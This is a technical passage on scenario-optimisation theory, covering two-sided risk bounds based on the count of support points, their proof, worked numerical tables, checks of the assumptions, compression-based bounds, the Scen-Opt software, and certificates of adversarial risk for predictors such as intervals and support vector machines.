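Garatti and Campi proved this result in 2019 for θ with finitely many components, and Campi and Garatti extended it in their paper on relaxation to infinite-dimensional spaces, which kernels require. It assumes that c and f are convex in θ, that the data are drawn independently from one distribution, that the program has a solution and a rule for breaking ties, and that non-accumulation holds. The distribution does not appear in the result.

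The equation is easier to read after a change of variable. Put v = 1 − t, multiply by N·v^(k+1), and write B(n, v) for the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability v. The equation becomes

N·v·P{B(N, v) = k} = (β/2) · P{B(N, v) > k} + (β/6) · [P{B(4N + 1, v) > k} − P{B(N + 1, v) > k}].

When v is well above k/N, getting more than k heads is almost certain in every case, so the right side is close to β/2. When v is well below k/N, getting more than k heads is very unlikely in N tosses but, unless k is small, almost certain in 4N + 1 tosses, so the right side is close to β/6. So ε_up(k) is the value above k/N at which N·v·P{B(N, v) = k} has fallen to about β/2, and ε_low(k) is the value below k/N at which it has fallen to about β/6. In effect, the bounds rule out a risk v when a coin that lands heads with probability v would very rarely give exactly k heads in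 N tosses.

For N = 500 and β = 0.0001, solving the equation gives these values.

| Complexity k | k/N | Lower bound on risk | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4% | 0 | 5.5% |
| 24 | 4.8% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| 67 | 13.4% | 7.2% | 21.8% |

We can check the middle row. At v = 10.8%, N·v is about 54 and the chance of exactly 24 heads in 500 tosses is about 9.3 in ten million. Their product is 0.00005, which is β/2. The lower bound is zero for k below 9, because so few points cannot rule out a risk of practically zero.

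Someone who tolerates a 15% risk and finds k = 7 knows from the upper bound of 5.5% that a narrower band would be acceptable. With k = 67, the lower bound is 7.2%, so a user who needs a risk below 5% knows that the band is too risky without setting aside any test data.

### Why the bounds hold

The proof extends the derivation of the binomial sum to programs whose complexity varies. Let F_k(v) be the probability that, when the relaxed program is fitted to k points alone, all k count towards the complexity and the predictor's risk is at most v. The functions F_0, F_1, F_2, ... depend on the problem and the distribution, and are unknown.

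Now take any sample size m and ask when the first k points are exactly the ones that count. This happens when all k count in the program fitted to them alone, and the resulting predictor handles each of the other m − k points. If its risk is v, the second condition has probability (1 − v)^(m−k). There are C(m, k) groups of k points, all with the same probability, and exactly one group of some size between 0 and m is the one that counts. Adding up all the possibilities gives

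sum over k from 0 to m of C(m, k) · ∫ (1 − v)^(m−k) dF_k(v) = 1, for m = 0, 1, 2, ….

For fully supported problems, only the k = d term contributes once m ≥ d, and the identities determine F_d completely. In general, many choices of the functions F_k satisfy the identities, so the proof derives a bound that holds for all of them.

The same reasoning gives the probability that the certificate is false. Call a risk v "bad for k" when it lies outside the range from ε_low(k) to ε_up(k). Then

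P{certificate false} = sum over k from 0 to N of C(N, k) · ∫ over bad v of (1 − v)^(N−k) dF_k(v).

Next, we multiply the identity for each m from 0 to N − 1 by β/(2N) and the identity for each m from N + 1 to 4N by β/(6N), then add them all up. There are N identities of the first kind and 3N of the second, so the right sides add up to β/2 + β/2 = β. On the left, we write g_k(v) for everything that multiplies dF_k(v). With t = 1 − v, g_k(v) is the right side of the equation for t₁ and t₂. So the sum over k of ∫ g_k(v) dF_k(v) equals β.

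If g_k(v) is at least C(N, k)(1 − v)^(N−k) wherever v is bad for k, then the probability of a false certificate is at most the sum of these integrals, which is β. Dividing g_k by C(N, k) t^(N−k) gives a sum of positive multiples of powers of t, and the inequality holds where this sum is at least 1. The identities for samples smaller than N contribute negative powers, which are large when t is near 0, and the identities for larger samples contribute positive powers, which are large when t is large. Each power is convex in ln t, so the sum is too, and it can be below 1 only on a single interval. That interval runs from t₁ to t₂ and corresponds to the risks between ε_low(k) and ε_up(k). The inequality holds everywhere else, which completes the proof.

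The smaller samples therefore produce the upper bound and the larger ones the lower bound. The user never collects these other samples, which enter only through identities that must hold for the same F_k. The upper limit 4N is a convenient choice. Garatti and Campi prove the result for any number H of larger samples, with weights β/(2H), and note that choosing an H other than 3N can tighten the bounds when N is small.

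### The upper bound alone

Many users need only an upper bound. They can spend all of β on the smaller samples by giving each identity from m = 0 to m = N − 1 the weight β/N. The equation becomes

C(N, k) t^(N−k) = (β/N) · [sum over i from k to N − 1 of C(i, k) t^(i−k)],

which has one solution t(k) between 0 and 1 for each k below N, and ε_up(k) = 1 − t(k). In terms of coin tosses it is N·v·P{B(N, v) = k} = β · P{B(N, v) > k}. For N = 500 and β = 0.0001, the bounds are 5.3% for k = 7, 10.5% for k = 24 and 21.5% for k = 67. Giving up the lower bound thus gains at most 0.3 percentage points.

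The better reason to use this version is that it needs fewer assumptions. The 2016 theorem, which spread β over N + 1 identities, required the support constraints alone to reproduce the solution with probability one. In *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, Campi and Garatti (2023) dropped that condition and proved the version with weights β/N. For example, this version still holds when several data points coincide, but the two-sided theorem does not.

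### How quickly the two bounds meet

The equation has no closed-form solution, but there are explicit formulas that bracket it. Garatti and Campi, in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, show that for k between 1 and N − 1

ε_up(k) ≤ k/N + ((√k + 1)/N) · [2 + ln(2/β) + ln(k + 1)].

Their formula from below is

ε_low(k) ≥ (k − √k · [½ + ln(2 + 12(k + 1)/β)]) / (N + 1),

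valid whenever the right side is at least (k + 1)/(4N + 2). These are poor substitutes for solving the equation. For N = 500, k = 24 and β = 0.0001 the first gives 22.6%, against a true value of 10.8%, and the second is negative at this β for every k below about 320. They are useful because they show how the bounds behave as N grows.

Both bounds approach k/N as N grows, and they depend on β only through its logarithm. If k stays fixed, their distance from k/N shrinks like 1/N. If k grows in proportion to N, the distance shrinks at least as fast as ln(N)/√N, close to the 1/√N rate at which an ordinary average converges. Solving the equation with k/N held at 4.8% and β = 0.0001 illustrates the second case.

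| N | k | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| 5,000 | 240 | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 50,000 | 2,400 | 4.3% | 5.3% |

A hundred times more data narrows the gap about ninefold. The difference between k/N and the risk therefore tends to zero as N grows, whatever the problem or distribution, so k/N is a consistent estimate of the risk. The share of points outside the band is not guaranteed to converge to the risk, because the points on the edge can remain a fixed fraction of the data if the predictor becomes more complex as N grows.

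A bound based on the count does not always converge to k/N. Garatti and Campi show that the one Campi, Garatti and Ramponi published in 2018 for non-convex problems does not. With k/N fixed at 4.8%, it converges to a value above 18% as the amount of data grows.

### A test on 2,000 noisy points

Campi and Garatti tested the two-sided bounds on synthetic data. They drew 2,000 inputs m uniformly from −3 to 3 and set each output to the sinc function, sin(πm)/(πm), plus Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. They fitted the band with the Gaussian kernel and τ = 0.01, and chose ρ = (3/5)⁹, about 0.01, after trying 15 values.

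The resulting band had k = 105. At β = 0.0001 the theorem puts its risk between 3.2% and 8%. Since 1/ρ is about 99.2, at most 99 of the training points were outside the band, so at least six were on its edge.

They then drew 200 new training sets of 2,000 points each, fitted the band to each set with the same ρ, and estimated each band's risk on 10,000 fresh points. All 200 risks lay between the bounds for their own value of k. This is weak evidence about β, since a method that failed for one training set in a hundred would still pass such a test about 13% of the time. The runs are better evidence that the bounds could not be made much tighter, because the risks spread over most of the range between the two curves. The data met every assumption by construction, which real measurements may not.

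### Software

Garatti and Campi include a short MATLAB function with their 2019 proof. It takes k, N and β and finds both bounds by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the solution until the interval is small enough. The Python library pyuncertainnumber implements the same formula.

Scen-Opt, which Wooding and colleagues released in 2026, also solves the program and does the counting. It accepts linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs (the last have constraints on matrices), each with or without relaxation, and runs in a web browser or on the user's machine. To find k, it uses the solver's multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint pushes on the solution. Constraints that the solution breaks, and those that hold it in place, have nonzero multipliers. Scen-Opt solves the program again with only these constraints to confirm that they reproduce the optimum,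 then tries to remove them one at a time. If it can remove one that lies on the boundary, it warns that the lower bound may not hold. It can run this check only on training sets that the user has drawn, so the user remains responsible for the lower bound.

A solver places points on the edge only up to rounding error, so in hand-written code a test for f(θ*, δ_i) ≥ 0 will miss some of them and make k too small. For the upper bound, it is safer to count every point within a small tolerance of the edge, because an overcount only raises that bound. An overcount also raises the lower bound, which may then be too high.

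### The guarantee covers the pair, not the count in hand

The theorem concerns two random quantities jointly, the complexity and the risk. Garatti and Campi illustrated this with 1,000 random points in 400 dimensions. Their program finds the lowest ceiling for each coordinate that keeps all the points below it. They solved it 100,000 times for each of two distributions of the points. The risk was distributed quite differently in the two cases, so no statement about the risk alone could be tight for both. But when they plotted the risk against the complexity k, the results for both cases were concentrated between the same two curves, ε_low(k) and ε_up(k).

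As with the ball, β limits the share of failures among all training sets, not among those with a particular count. But if a count of 24 has probability p, the certificate fails for at most a fraction β/p of the training sets with that count. With β = 10⁻⁶ and p = 0.01, that fraction is at most one in 10,000. The bound is useless for counts that almost never occur, and the user cannot tell from the data whether the observed count is one of them.

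Garatti and Campi proved in their 2023 paper on conditional assessments that no better analysis can remove this gap. Their counterexample is a program that finds the lowest point in the plane satisfying all the constraints. With probability 1 − q, a data point requires θ to lie above a V whose tip is at a random point on a horizontal line. With probability q, it requires θ to lie above a U whose tip is at a random height on a vertical line, with all the Us below all the Vs. If the sample contains two or more Vs, the solution lies where the arms of two Vs cross, and the count is 2. The count is 1 only when the sample contains at most one V. In that case the solution fails on practically every new V, so its risk is at least 1 − q.

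Suppose q = 0.1 and N = 20. Whenever k = 1, the risk is at least 90%, but the theorem's upper bound for k = 1 at β = 0.0001 is about 54%, so the certificate is false every time. The theorem is still correct, because k = 1 occurs with probability only 1.8 · 10⁻¹⁸. Making q small enough brings the risk at k = 1 as close to 100% as one likes. Since the user knows neither q nor the shapes, no formula based on the data alone can usefully bound the risk given k = 1.

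Some prior information about the count solves the problem. Let p_k be the probability that a training set gives the count k, which is unknown, and describe what the user believes about it by a prior distribution. The probability that the count is k and the risk also exceeds ε is at most p_k. It is also at most

b_k(ε) = C(N, k) · (1 − ε)^(N−k),

because there are C(N, k) possible groups of k points, and a predictor with risk above ε handles all the other N − k points with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). Dividing by the probability of the count gives

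P{Risk(θ*) > ε, given count k} ≤ (average of the smaller of p_k and b_k(ε)) / (average of p_k),

where both averages are over the prior. Garatti and Campi also derive a tighter but longer formula for b_k(ε).

The prior can be very weak. In the example with the Vs and Us, suppose the user is almost certain that q = 0.1 but gives one chance in ten million to q = 1, in which case every constraint is a U and the count is always 1. Once the user sees k = 1, the value q = 1 is overwhelmingly more likely, because q = 0.1 would have required an event of probability 1.8 · 10⁻¹⁸. The formula then bounds the probability that the risk exceeds 50% by about 4 in 100,000. A user who was certain of q = 1 from the start would get almost the same bound. Only a user who excludes q = 1 entirely gets no useful bound below 90%, and given that belief, a high risk is the right conclusion.

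If the user has solved similar problems before, they can base the prior on the counts from those runs, with some spread around the observed frequencies to allow for chance. Otherwise, they can start from a flat prior, which treats every distribution of the count as equally plausible.

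## Checking the assumptions, and what to do when they fail

Besides convexity, the two-sided bounds require independent draws from one distribution, a program that has a solution, a fixed rule for breaking ties, and non-accumulation. The solver's output shows when there is no solution, but not when the data are dependent. Dependent data can invalidate both bounds, whereas a failure of non-accumulation invalidates only the lower one.

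### Independent draws from one distribution

The binomial sum requires 230 measurements to certify the interval's risk at 5% with β = 0.0001. Suppose a file contains 230 records, but the logging system wrote each of 115 measurements twice. The interval is then the same as if each had been recorded once. The chance that its risk exceeds 5% is 0.95^114 · [1 + 0.05 · 114], or about 1.9%, nearly 200 times the stated β.

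Exact copies of a record are easy to find, but near copies, such as readings taken one second apart or several scans of the same patient, look like ordinary data. If the records have a time order, plotting each error against the next one can expose the dependence. Otherwise the user has to find out how the data were collected. When records come in independent groups, such as patients, the user can treat each group as one data point and count the predictor as failing on a group if it fails on any member. N is then the number of groups, so the bound is weaker but still valid.

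Users can also create dependence by rescaling every input with the mean and spread of the training set, because each rescaled point then depends on all the others. Computing the mean and spread from separate data avoids this.

*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extends several standard bounds to dependent data, including some for scenario optimisation, without assuming anything about how fast the dependence fades. These bounds cover all predictors in a class at once, as Lauer's margin bound does. The binomial sum relies on independence in a different way, and the paper leaves open whether it extends to dependent data. The count-based bounds have the same problem, because their proof multiplies the probabilities that the predictor handles each remaining point, which requires independence.

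The distribution must also be the one that the predictor will meet, and deployment data from another distribution need a separate correction.

### A solution for every sample size

The theorem requires a solution for samples of every size, including the empty one, because its proof uses identities for all sizes from 0 to 4N. A plain scenario program has no solution when its constraints contradict one another, as when a straight line must separate two overlapping classes. Relaxation removes the contradiction because each ξ_i can be as large as its constraint requires.

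The relaxed program can also fail by having no minimum. Suppose the relaxed interval is fitted to five points with ρ = 0.1 and without the constraint h ≥ 0. Lowering h by 1 takes 1 off the objective and adds at most 0.5 in penalties, so the objective falls without limit. Wooding and colleagues warn that a small ρ can have this effect unless θ is restricted to a bounded region. Support vector regression avoids this by requiring γ ≥ 0, which keeps the objective from going below zero.

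### A rule for ties

With ρ = 0.5, the numbers 3, 5, 8, 9 and 14 have many best intervals, because any interval with its left end between 3 and 5 and its right end between 9 and 14 has the objective value 5.5. One solver may return [4, 12] and another [3, 14], and reordering the data may change the answer. The count of points outside the interval or on its edge is also affected. Two points lie outside [4, 12] and none on its edge, but those two points do not determine the interval.

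The user can break ties by minimising a second convex function over the tied solutions, and a third if ties remain. Choosing the smallest half-width gives [5, 9], with k = 4. These functions depend only on θ, so the order of the data doesn't affect the choice. For the support vector band, Campi and Garatti take the smallest γ and then the b closest to zero. Tied solutions always have the same w, because averaging two solutions with different w would lower ‖w‖². In code, the user can solve a second program that holds the objective at its optimum, or add a strictly convex penalty to the original cost.

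### Non-accumulation and degenerate solutions

Non-accumulation usually holds for measurements that can take any value in a range, but often fails for whole numbers, categories, coarsely rounded readings and readings from a saturated sensor.

Suppose the data are 100 rolls of a die, 17 of them sixes, and the predictor is a threshold at the largest roll. No future roll can exceed 6, so the risk is zero. There are three plausible ways to count the rolls that determine the threshold. The upper bounds below use the one-sided formula with β = 0.0001.

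| What the user counts | k | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls whose removal changes the threshold | 0 | 11.0% |
| Rolls needed to rebuild the threshold | 1 | 13.6% |
| Rolls on the boundary | 17 | 38.1% |

Removing any one of the 17 sixes leaves the threshold unchanged, so no roll is a support constraint. But any one six is enough to rebuild the threshold, so the correct count is 1. A solution is degenerate when several different subsets of the data rebuild it, each with no unnecessary points. Using a count of 17 gives a valid but loose upper bound on the risk and a false lower bound of 4.5%.

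*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) notes that in convex problems, ruling out degeneracy often amounts to ruling out concentrated probability mass. It extends the approach to several risks at once but still assumes non-degeneracy, so anyone using a newer extension should check whether the theorem it builds on makes the same assumption.

To get a lower bound for rounded data, a user can add a small independent random amount to each reading so that no value repeats. The certificate then covers new readings altered in the same way.

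### Support vector data description

Support vector data description looks for a ball that holds most of the data and little empty space. It fails on a new point that falls outside the ball. For data points p_1, …, p_N the program is

minimise γ + ρ · (ξ_1 + … + ξ_N) subject to ‖p_i − c‖² − γ ≤ ξ_i, ξ_i ≥ 0 and γ ≥ 0,

where c is the centre and γ the squared radius. With a kernel, the ball lies in the space of features and can have a complicated shape in the original space.

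Campi and Garatti checked the assumptions for this program. A solution exists because the best centre lies in the finite-dimensional space that the data span. The best centre is unique. More than one radius can be optimal only when ρ = 1/M for a whole number M, and they then choose the smallest. Non-accumulation here means that every sphere has probability zero, whatever its centre and radius. Under these conditions, the two-sided theorem applies, where k is the number of training points on or outside the sphere.

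Data scaled to unit length break the condition because they all lie on one sphere. In the plane, the smallest circle containing the points is the unit circle once they no longer fit into half of it. All N points are then on its edge and its risk is zero, yet some three of them are enough to determine it.

A Gaussian kernel also gives every feature vector unit length, because K(m, m) = 1, so the condition fails for balls centred at the origin. The fitted centre is never the origin, because it is a weighted average of vectors with positive inner products. Anyone who still wants to avoid the issue can use the upper bound alone.

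### Support vector machines

The support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² + ρ · (ξ_1 + … + ξ_N) subject to 1 − y_i(⟨w, u_i⟩ − b) ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0. When w = 0 and b = −1, the constraint function is 1 − y, which is zero for every point labelled 1, so non-accumulation fails whenever that label has positive probability.

This does happen at the optimum, for example when all the training labels are 1. The solution is then w = 0 and b = −1, every training point is on the boundary, and any single point is enough to recover the solution. Mixed labels can have the same effect when the rare class is scattered among the common one, so that no direction separates them. With 960 labels of 1 and 40 of −1, for example, a solution with w = 0 has 960 points on the boundary and 40 beyond it. Counting all 1,000 gives k = N, which makes the upper bound useless and the lower bound far too high.

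Campi and Garatti repair this in three steps.

1. They replace the 1 in each constraint with 1 − αz_i, where z_i is a random number between 0 and 1 and α is small. For fixed w and b, only one value of z_i can put a given data point on the boundary, so non-accumulation holds and the theorem applies.
2. They let α shrink to zero. If w ≠ 0, the count and the risk converge to those of the original program, provided that the inputs do not concentrate on any hyperplane.
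3. They treat the two classifiers with w = 0, "always 1" and "always −1", as separate programs with nothing left to optimise. The count for each is the number of training points with the other label.

The theorem's bounds hold for each of the three programs with probability at least 1 − β, so they hold for all three together with probability at least 1 − 3β. When w ≠ 0, k is still the number of points on or beyond the boundary, but when w = 0 it is the size of the smaller class. For the data with 960 labels in one class and 40 in the other, k = 40, and with β = 0.0001 the risk lies between 1.7% and 7.7%.

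The condition on hyperplanes is necessary. Suppose the input is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the label equals the input. With a large enough ρ, the solution is w = 1 and b = 0. Every training point then lies on the boundary, so the count is N even though the risk is zero.

These bounds apply to the probability that a new point breaks its constraint. This can be much higher than the probability that it gets the wrong label, because a point whose score y(⟨w, u⟩ − b) lies between 0 and 1 breaks its constraint but is labelled correctly. The certificate therefore gives only an upper bound on the misclassification rate. Suppose the inputs of the two classes are normally distributed around 1 and −1 with standard deviation 0.5. By symmetry the dividing point is about 0, and the classifier mislabels 2.3% of new points whatever the size of w. But half of all new points break their constraint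 if w = 1, and 6.7% do if w = 4. A smaller ρ produces a smaller w, so here it raises the certified risk without changing the error rate.

### An upper bound without conditions on the distribution

Garatti and Campi (2021), in *The risk of making decisions from data*, proved that the upper bound still holds under degeneracy. Their result covers any decision rule that ignores the order of the data, keeps its decision when new data are compatible with it, and changes the decision when they are not. In one of their examples, a non-convex problem with three data points, the first and second points give the same solution as all three, and so do the first and third.

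Campi and Garatti's 2023 compression theory generalises this. A compression function c picks a subset c(U) from any data set U. For the interval, c(U) is the smallest and the largest number in U. The theory bounds the probability of change φ, which is the probability that adding a new data point to c(U) makes c pick something other than c(U).

The compression function must have a property that Campi and Garatti call preference: if it does not pick a subset from U, it cannot pick that subset after more points are added to U. Equivalently, deleting points that the function did not pick leaves its choice unchanged. The interval's compression function has this property. The rule "pick the median, or the lower of the two middle numbers if the count is even" does not, because it picks 1 from {1, 2} but 2 from {1, 2, 3}.

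With preference as the only condition on c,

Probability, over training sets, that φ ≤ ε_up(k) is at least 1 − β,

where k is the size of c(U) and ε_up is the one-sided function with weights β/N. The data must still be independent draws from one distribution, but that distribution can be anything.

The proof changes the earlier argument at one point. Let G_{k,m} describe the distribution of φ over samples of size m in which the function picks exactly the first k points. In the non-degenerate case, each additional point multiplies this by 1 − v, where v is the value of φ. Preference gives only an inequality:

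dG_{k,m+1}(v) ≤ (1 − v) · dG_{k,m}(v).

For the compression function to select the first k points from m + 1 points, it must also select them from the first m, and adding the new point to those k points must not change their compression. These two conditions are not always sufficient, because the function may switch to another subset that gives the same solution once the new point is available.

As before, the sum over k of C(m, k) · ∫ dG_{k,m}(v) is 1 for every m. Multiplying these identities by β/N, adding them up for m from 0 to N − 1, and applying the inequality repeatedly gives

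β ≥ sum over k of ∫ (β/N) · [sum over m from k to N − 1 of C(m, k)(1 − v)^(−(N−m))] dG_{k,N}(v).

Wherever v exceeds ε_up(k), the factor in front of dG_{k,N}(v) is at least C(N, k), so the right side is at least the probability that the certificate is false. The lower bound relies on samples of size greater than N, for which the inequality is the reverse of what is needed.

### From compression to risk

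A bound on φ is also a bound on risk when the compressed set is enough to rebuild the predictor and contains every training point on which the predictor fails. Any new point on which the predictor fails then changes the compression, so the risk is at most φ.

Both requirements matter. If the threshold is the second-largest of N numbers and the compression function keeps only the largest, the compressed set contains the single failure but cannot rebuild the threshold. A new number between the two largest exceeds the threshold, so it is a failure, but it does not change the compressed set. The count is 1, but the average risk is 2/(N + 1), which is the value for a count of 2.

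If the compressed set rebuilds the predictor but omits some failures, the user can add them. Campi and Garatti prove that the enlarged compression function still has the preference property. Let V be any set between the enlarged compressed set and U. V contains c(U), so by preference c(V) = c(U), and V yields the same predictor. V also contains all of that predictor's failures, so the enlarged function picks the same subset from V as from U. The upper bound then applies with k equal to the size of the enlarged set. This construction also underlies Pick-to-Learn, a method for certifying learners such as neural networks.

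For the support vector machine, the compressed set consists of the points that break their constraints and the smallest group of boundary points needed to rebuild w and b. The resulting misclassification bound has confidence 1 − β, rather than 1 − 3β, and needs no condition on hyperplanes, but it can be looser than the bound from the earlier repair. With 960 labels of 1, 40 of −1 and w = 0, the predictor always answers 1, so all 40 points labelled −1 break their constraints and are in the compressed set. The set must contain more points labelled 1 than −1 to rebuild this predictor, so it has at least 81 points. At β = 0.0001, the upper bound is then at least 12.8%, compared with 7.7% from the earlier repair.

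### How the rate compares

Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020) studied the same property, which they call stability, in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*. When the predictor handles every training point, their bound on the risk is a constant multiple of (k + ln(1/β))/N. The bound for general compression schemes has an extra factor of ln N. However, the constant in Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound is not 1, so it does not approach k/N as ε_up(k) does.

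When the predictor fails on a fraction r of the training points, the two results bound the gap between the risk and r. With k the size of the compressed set before the failures join it, and β fixed, the gaps are of the following orders:

- Hanneke and Kontorovich: √(r(k + 1)/N) + (k + 1)/N
- Campi and Garatti: k/N + [√(r/N) + √(k + 1)/N] · √ln N

In the second expression, k no longer multiplies r/N under the square root. If r stays fixed and k grows like √N, the gap shrinks like N^(−1/4) in the first expression and like √(ln N/N) in the second. For N = 10,000, these rates give 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constants. If k grows more slowly than ln N, the gap shrinks faster in the first. Both rates are faster than the best possible rate for compression schemes without preference.

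To get actual numbers, the user should solve the equation for ε_up. For example, with N = 10,000, a compressed set of 100 points and 1,000 failures outside it, k is 1,100 and the certified risk at β = 0.0001 is 12.6%.

### Why the lower bound needs more

Campi and Garatti give an example in which preference holds but no useful lower bound is possible. Every draw returns the same value, and the compression function keeps up to M copies and discards the rest. Once N reaches M, another copy doesn't change the number kept, so φ = 0. But k = M, and M can be any number. With N = 200, M = 100 and β = 0.0001, the two-sided formula would give a lower bound of 33%, even though φ = 0.

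Their two-sided theorem therefore adds two conditions to preference. The first is that no single value may have positive probability, which rules out the example. The second is that if each of several new points would leave the compression unchanged when added alone, adding them all together must also leave it unchanged, except with probability zero. The second condition always holds when the compressed set consists of the constraints that determine a robust solution, because adding constraints that the solution already satisfies cannot move it.

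A lower bound on the risk itself also requires every change of compression to imply a failure. Support vector machines do not meet this condition, because a correctly classified point with a score between 0 and 1 changes the compression. Support vector regression meets it if the output has no concentrated mass at any given input.

Campi and Garatti tested the two-sided bounds on a problem where all the conditions hold. They drew 1,000 points in three dimensions and formed their convex hull, the smallest convex body that contains them. The predictor fails when a new point falls outside the hull, and the compressed set consists of the hull's vertices. For a hull with 50 vertices, the bounds on the risk are 2.6% and 8.5% at β = 0.001.

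The experiment was repeated with points from a Gaussian distribution and with points spread uniformly over a cube. Plots of each hull's risk against its number of vertices showed two quite different clouds, but both lay between the same two curves and filled most of the gap between them. Any distribution with a density satisfies the conditions, so the user doesn't need to know which of the two produced the data.

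### Solver tolerance

Because of rounding error, the user's choice of cut-off determines which points count as lying on the boundary. Including a few doubtful points raises the upper bound only slightly, by about 0.3 percentage points each for N = 500 and β = 0.0001. Undercounting can produce a false certificate. For example, reporting 7 points when the true count is 24 would lower the bound from 10.8% to 5.5%. The lower bound also rises with the count, so a user who wants both bounds can compute the upper one from a generous count and the lower one from a strict count, since the true count then lies between the two.

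Scen-Opt keeps a constraint as a candidate if its multiplier exceeds 10⁻⁸. Some solvers leave small multipliers on constraints that are not active at the solution, so the toolbox also records how far the solution is from each constraint's boundary. If the distance is ambiguous, it treats the constraint as active. If the candidates alone do not reproduce the optimum, it starts again from the full list of data points and tries removing them one by one. No point can be removed from the final set without changing the optimum, but the set may not be the smallest one that reproduces it. Using a larger set can only raise the upper bound.

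Two of the twelve benchmarks that Wooding and colleagues ran triggered the degeneracy warning. For these, Scen-Opt reported only upper bounds, of 1.0% for a problem with 3,127 data points and 14.1% for the radiation plan. Wooding and colleagues also warn about running several solves in parallel, for example with different values of ρ. If the solves share variables in memory, one can overwrite another's values and make the count too small.

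In non-convex problems, counting the points on the boundary can miss some of the points needed to rebuild the solution, even with exact arithmetic. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that a data point may be needed even if its constraint is not active at the solution. Such a point may rule out a better solution elsewhere, so the user has to test whether the counted points alone reproduce the solution.

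## Bounding the risk under adversarial perturbation

The certificates so far assume that new data points reach the predictor exactly as the distribution produced them. They don't cover points that someone has deliberately altered, for example by adding faint noise to an image or putting a sticker on a road sign. Researchers showed in 2013 and 2014 that slight changes of this kind can make very accurate neural networks misclassify an input.

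The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered copies of the data points to the training set. Critics have found that it can overfit more than ordinary training does, so success on altered training points doesn't reliably predict success on altered new ones. Campi and colleagues use only the training data to bound the probability of failure under attack. They keep the functions ε_low and ε_up but change the count that goes into them. Garatti's *Publications* lists work up to 2026 but no journal or conference version of the 2025 paper, so the preprint is the text to cite.

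### The adversarial region and the adversarial risk

Each data point δ has an adversarial region A_δ, the set of altered versions that an adversary may present in its place. In the simplest case, A_δ consists of the points δ + d, where d belongs to a fixed set of shifts A. If δ is an input-output pair (u, y), a shift can change the input, the output or both. If the adversary can attack only inputs, every shift in A leaves y unchanged. The region's shape and size may also vary between data points, which can model an adversary who attacks some points more strongly than others.

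A predictor fails adversarially on δ when it fails on at least one version in A_δ. The adversarial risk is the probability of this:

Risk_A(θ) = P{δ : f(θ, δ′) > 0 for some δ′ in A_δ}.

The distribution still produces δ, and the adversary chooses only its perturbed version. The definition assumes an adversary who knows the predictor and always picks the worst version, so a weaker adversary with the same region cannot cause a higher risk. If A contains only the zero shift, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk.

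Simple predictors have simple formulas for adversarial failure. When the adversary may move a number by up to r, the interval with centre m and half-width h fails adversarially on δ if |δ − m| + r > h. For a band around a straight line, a shift of the input by a distance of at most r changes ⟨w, u⟩ by up to r‖w‖, so the band fails adversarially on (u, y) if

|y − ⟨w, u⟩ − b| + r‖w‖ > γ.

A steep line is therefore more vulnerable to input attacks than a flat one. A band with w = 0 does not depend on the input, so these attacks cannot affect it, but it may have to be very wide.

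### Training on finitely many altered points

To make the predictor robust, the user would like to impose the constraint f(θ, δ′) ≤ ξ_i for every version δ′ in the region around δ_i. The region usually contains infinitely many points, and programs with infinitely many constraints are much harder to solve. Campi and colleagues instead pick a finite set of training perturbations Â = {d_1, …, d_M} and solve

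minimise c(θ) + ρ · (ξ_1 + … + ξ_N) subject to f(θ, δ_i + d_j) ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N and j = 1, …, M.

The M versions of a data point share a single ξ_i, so only the worst of them adds to the penalty. Let F(θ, δ) be the largest of the M values f(θ, δ + d_j). The robust program is the ordinary relaxed program with F in place of f, and F is convex in θ because the maximum of convex functions is convex. The earlier two-sided theorem would therefore bound the adversarial risk if the adversary could use only the M shifts in Â, but a new theorem is needed for an adversary who can use shifts outside Â.

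Adding altered copies of the data points does not increase the sample size N, which counts only the original points, because the copies of one point depend on one another. The copies do increase the computation. With M altered copies of each point, the program has N · M constraints instead of N, and with a kernel the solver has to find up to N · M weights, one for each altered input.

### Why training and certification use different sets

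Training on a finite set of perturbations sometimes protects against the whole perturbation region. A band around a straight line is a convex set in the space of pairs (u, y), so if it contains all the corners of a box, it contains the whole box. Training on the corners therefore gives the same protection as training on every point in the box. But a box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners, and a band around a curve is not convex, so it can contain the corners without containing the box.

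In other cases, a sensible-looking finite set misses the worst perturbation. Suppose A is a disk of radius r around each pair (u, y), and Â consists of the centre and the top, bottom, left and right points of the disk. For a line with slope 1, moving from the centre to any of the four outer points changes the vertical distance to the line by at most r, but moving to the worst point of the disk, which lies diagonally, changes it by √2 · r. A band around the line that just contains all five training versions of a data point can therefore miss part of its disk, and a certificate based only on Â would not count such failures.

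Campi and colleagues therefore use Â in training and A to define the risk, and the user may choose the two sets separately. For instance, a user can certify an ordinary predictor, trained with Â = {0}, against attacks that nobody considered during training. Someone who trained against small shifts can also check how the predictor would perform under larger ones.

### The adversarial complexity

The adversarial complexity k_A of a trained predictor θ* is the number of training points that meet at least one of these conditions:

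1. The predictor fails on some version of the point in A.
2. Some version of the point in Â lies exactly on the predictor's boundary.
3. The predictor fails on some version of the point in Â.

Each data point counts once, however many of its versions fail. The first condition measures how often the predictor fails under attack on the training set. As with ordinary risk, this frequency alone is too low an estimate, so the second condition adds the points that constrain the predictor. Points that meet the third condition also influence the solution through their penalties, even if the predictor handles all their versions in A. When Â lies inside A, the third condition implies the first and can be dropped.

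The second condition involves only Â. A version in A that touches the boundary without crossing it is not a failure, and training used it only if it also belongs to Â.

The earlier interval [3, 14] was fitted to the numbers 3, 5, 8, 9 and 14. If an adversary can move a number by up to 2.5, then with ordinary training 3 and 14 count because they are the endpoints and can also be pushed outside, and 5 counts because it can be moved to 2.5. The numbers 8 and 9 always stay inside, so k_A = 3, compared with an ordinary count of 2. If the user trains with Â = {−2.5, 0, 2.5} instead, the interval becomes [0.5, 16.5]. It contains every version of every point, and only 3 and 14 have a version on its edge, so k_A falls to 2, but the interval is 5 units wider.

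### The two results

Suppose that Â lies inside A. Then

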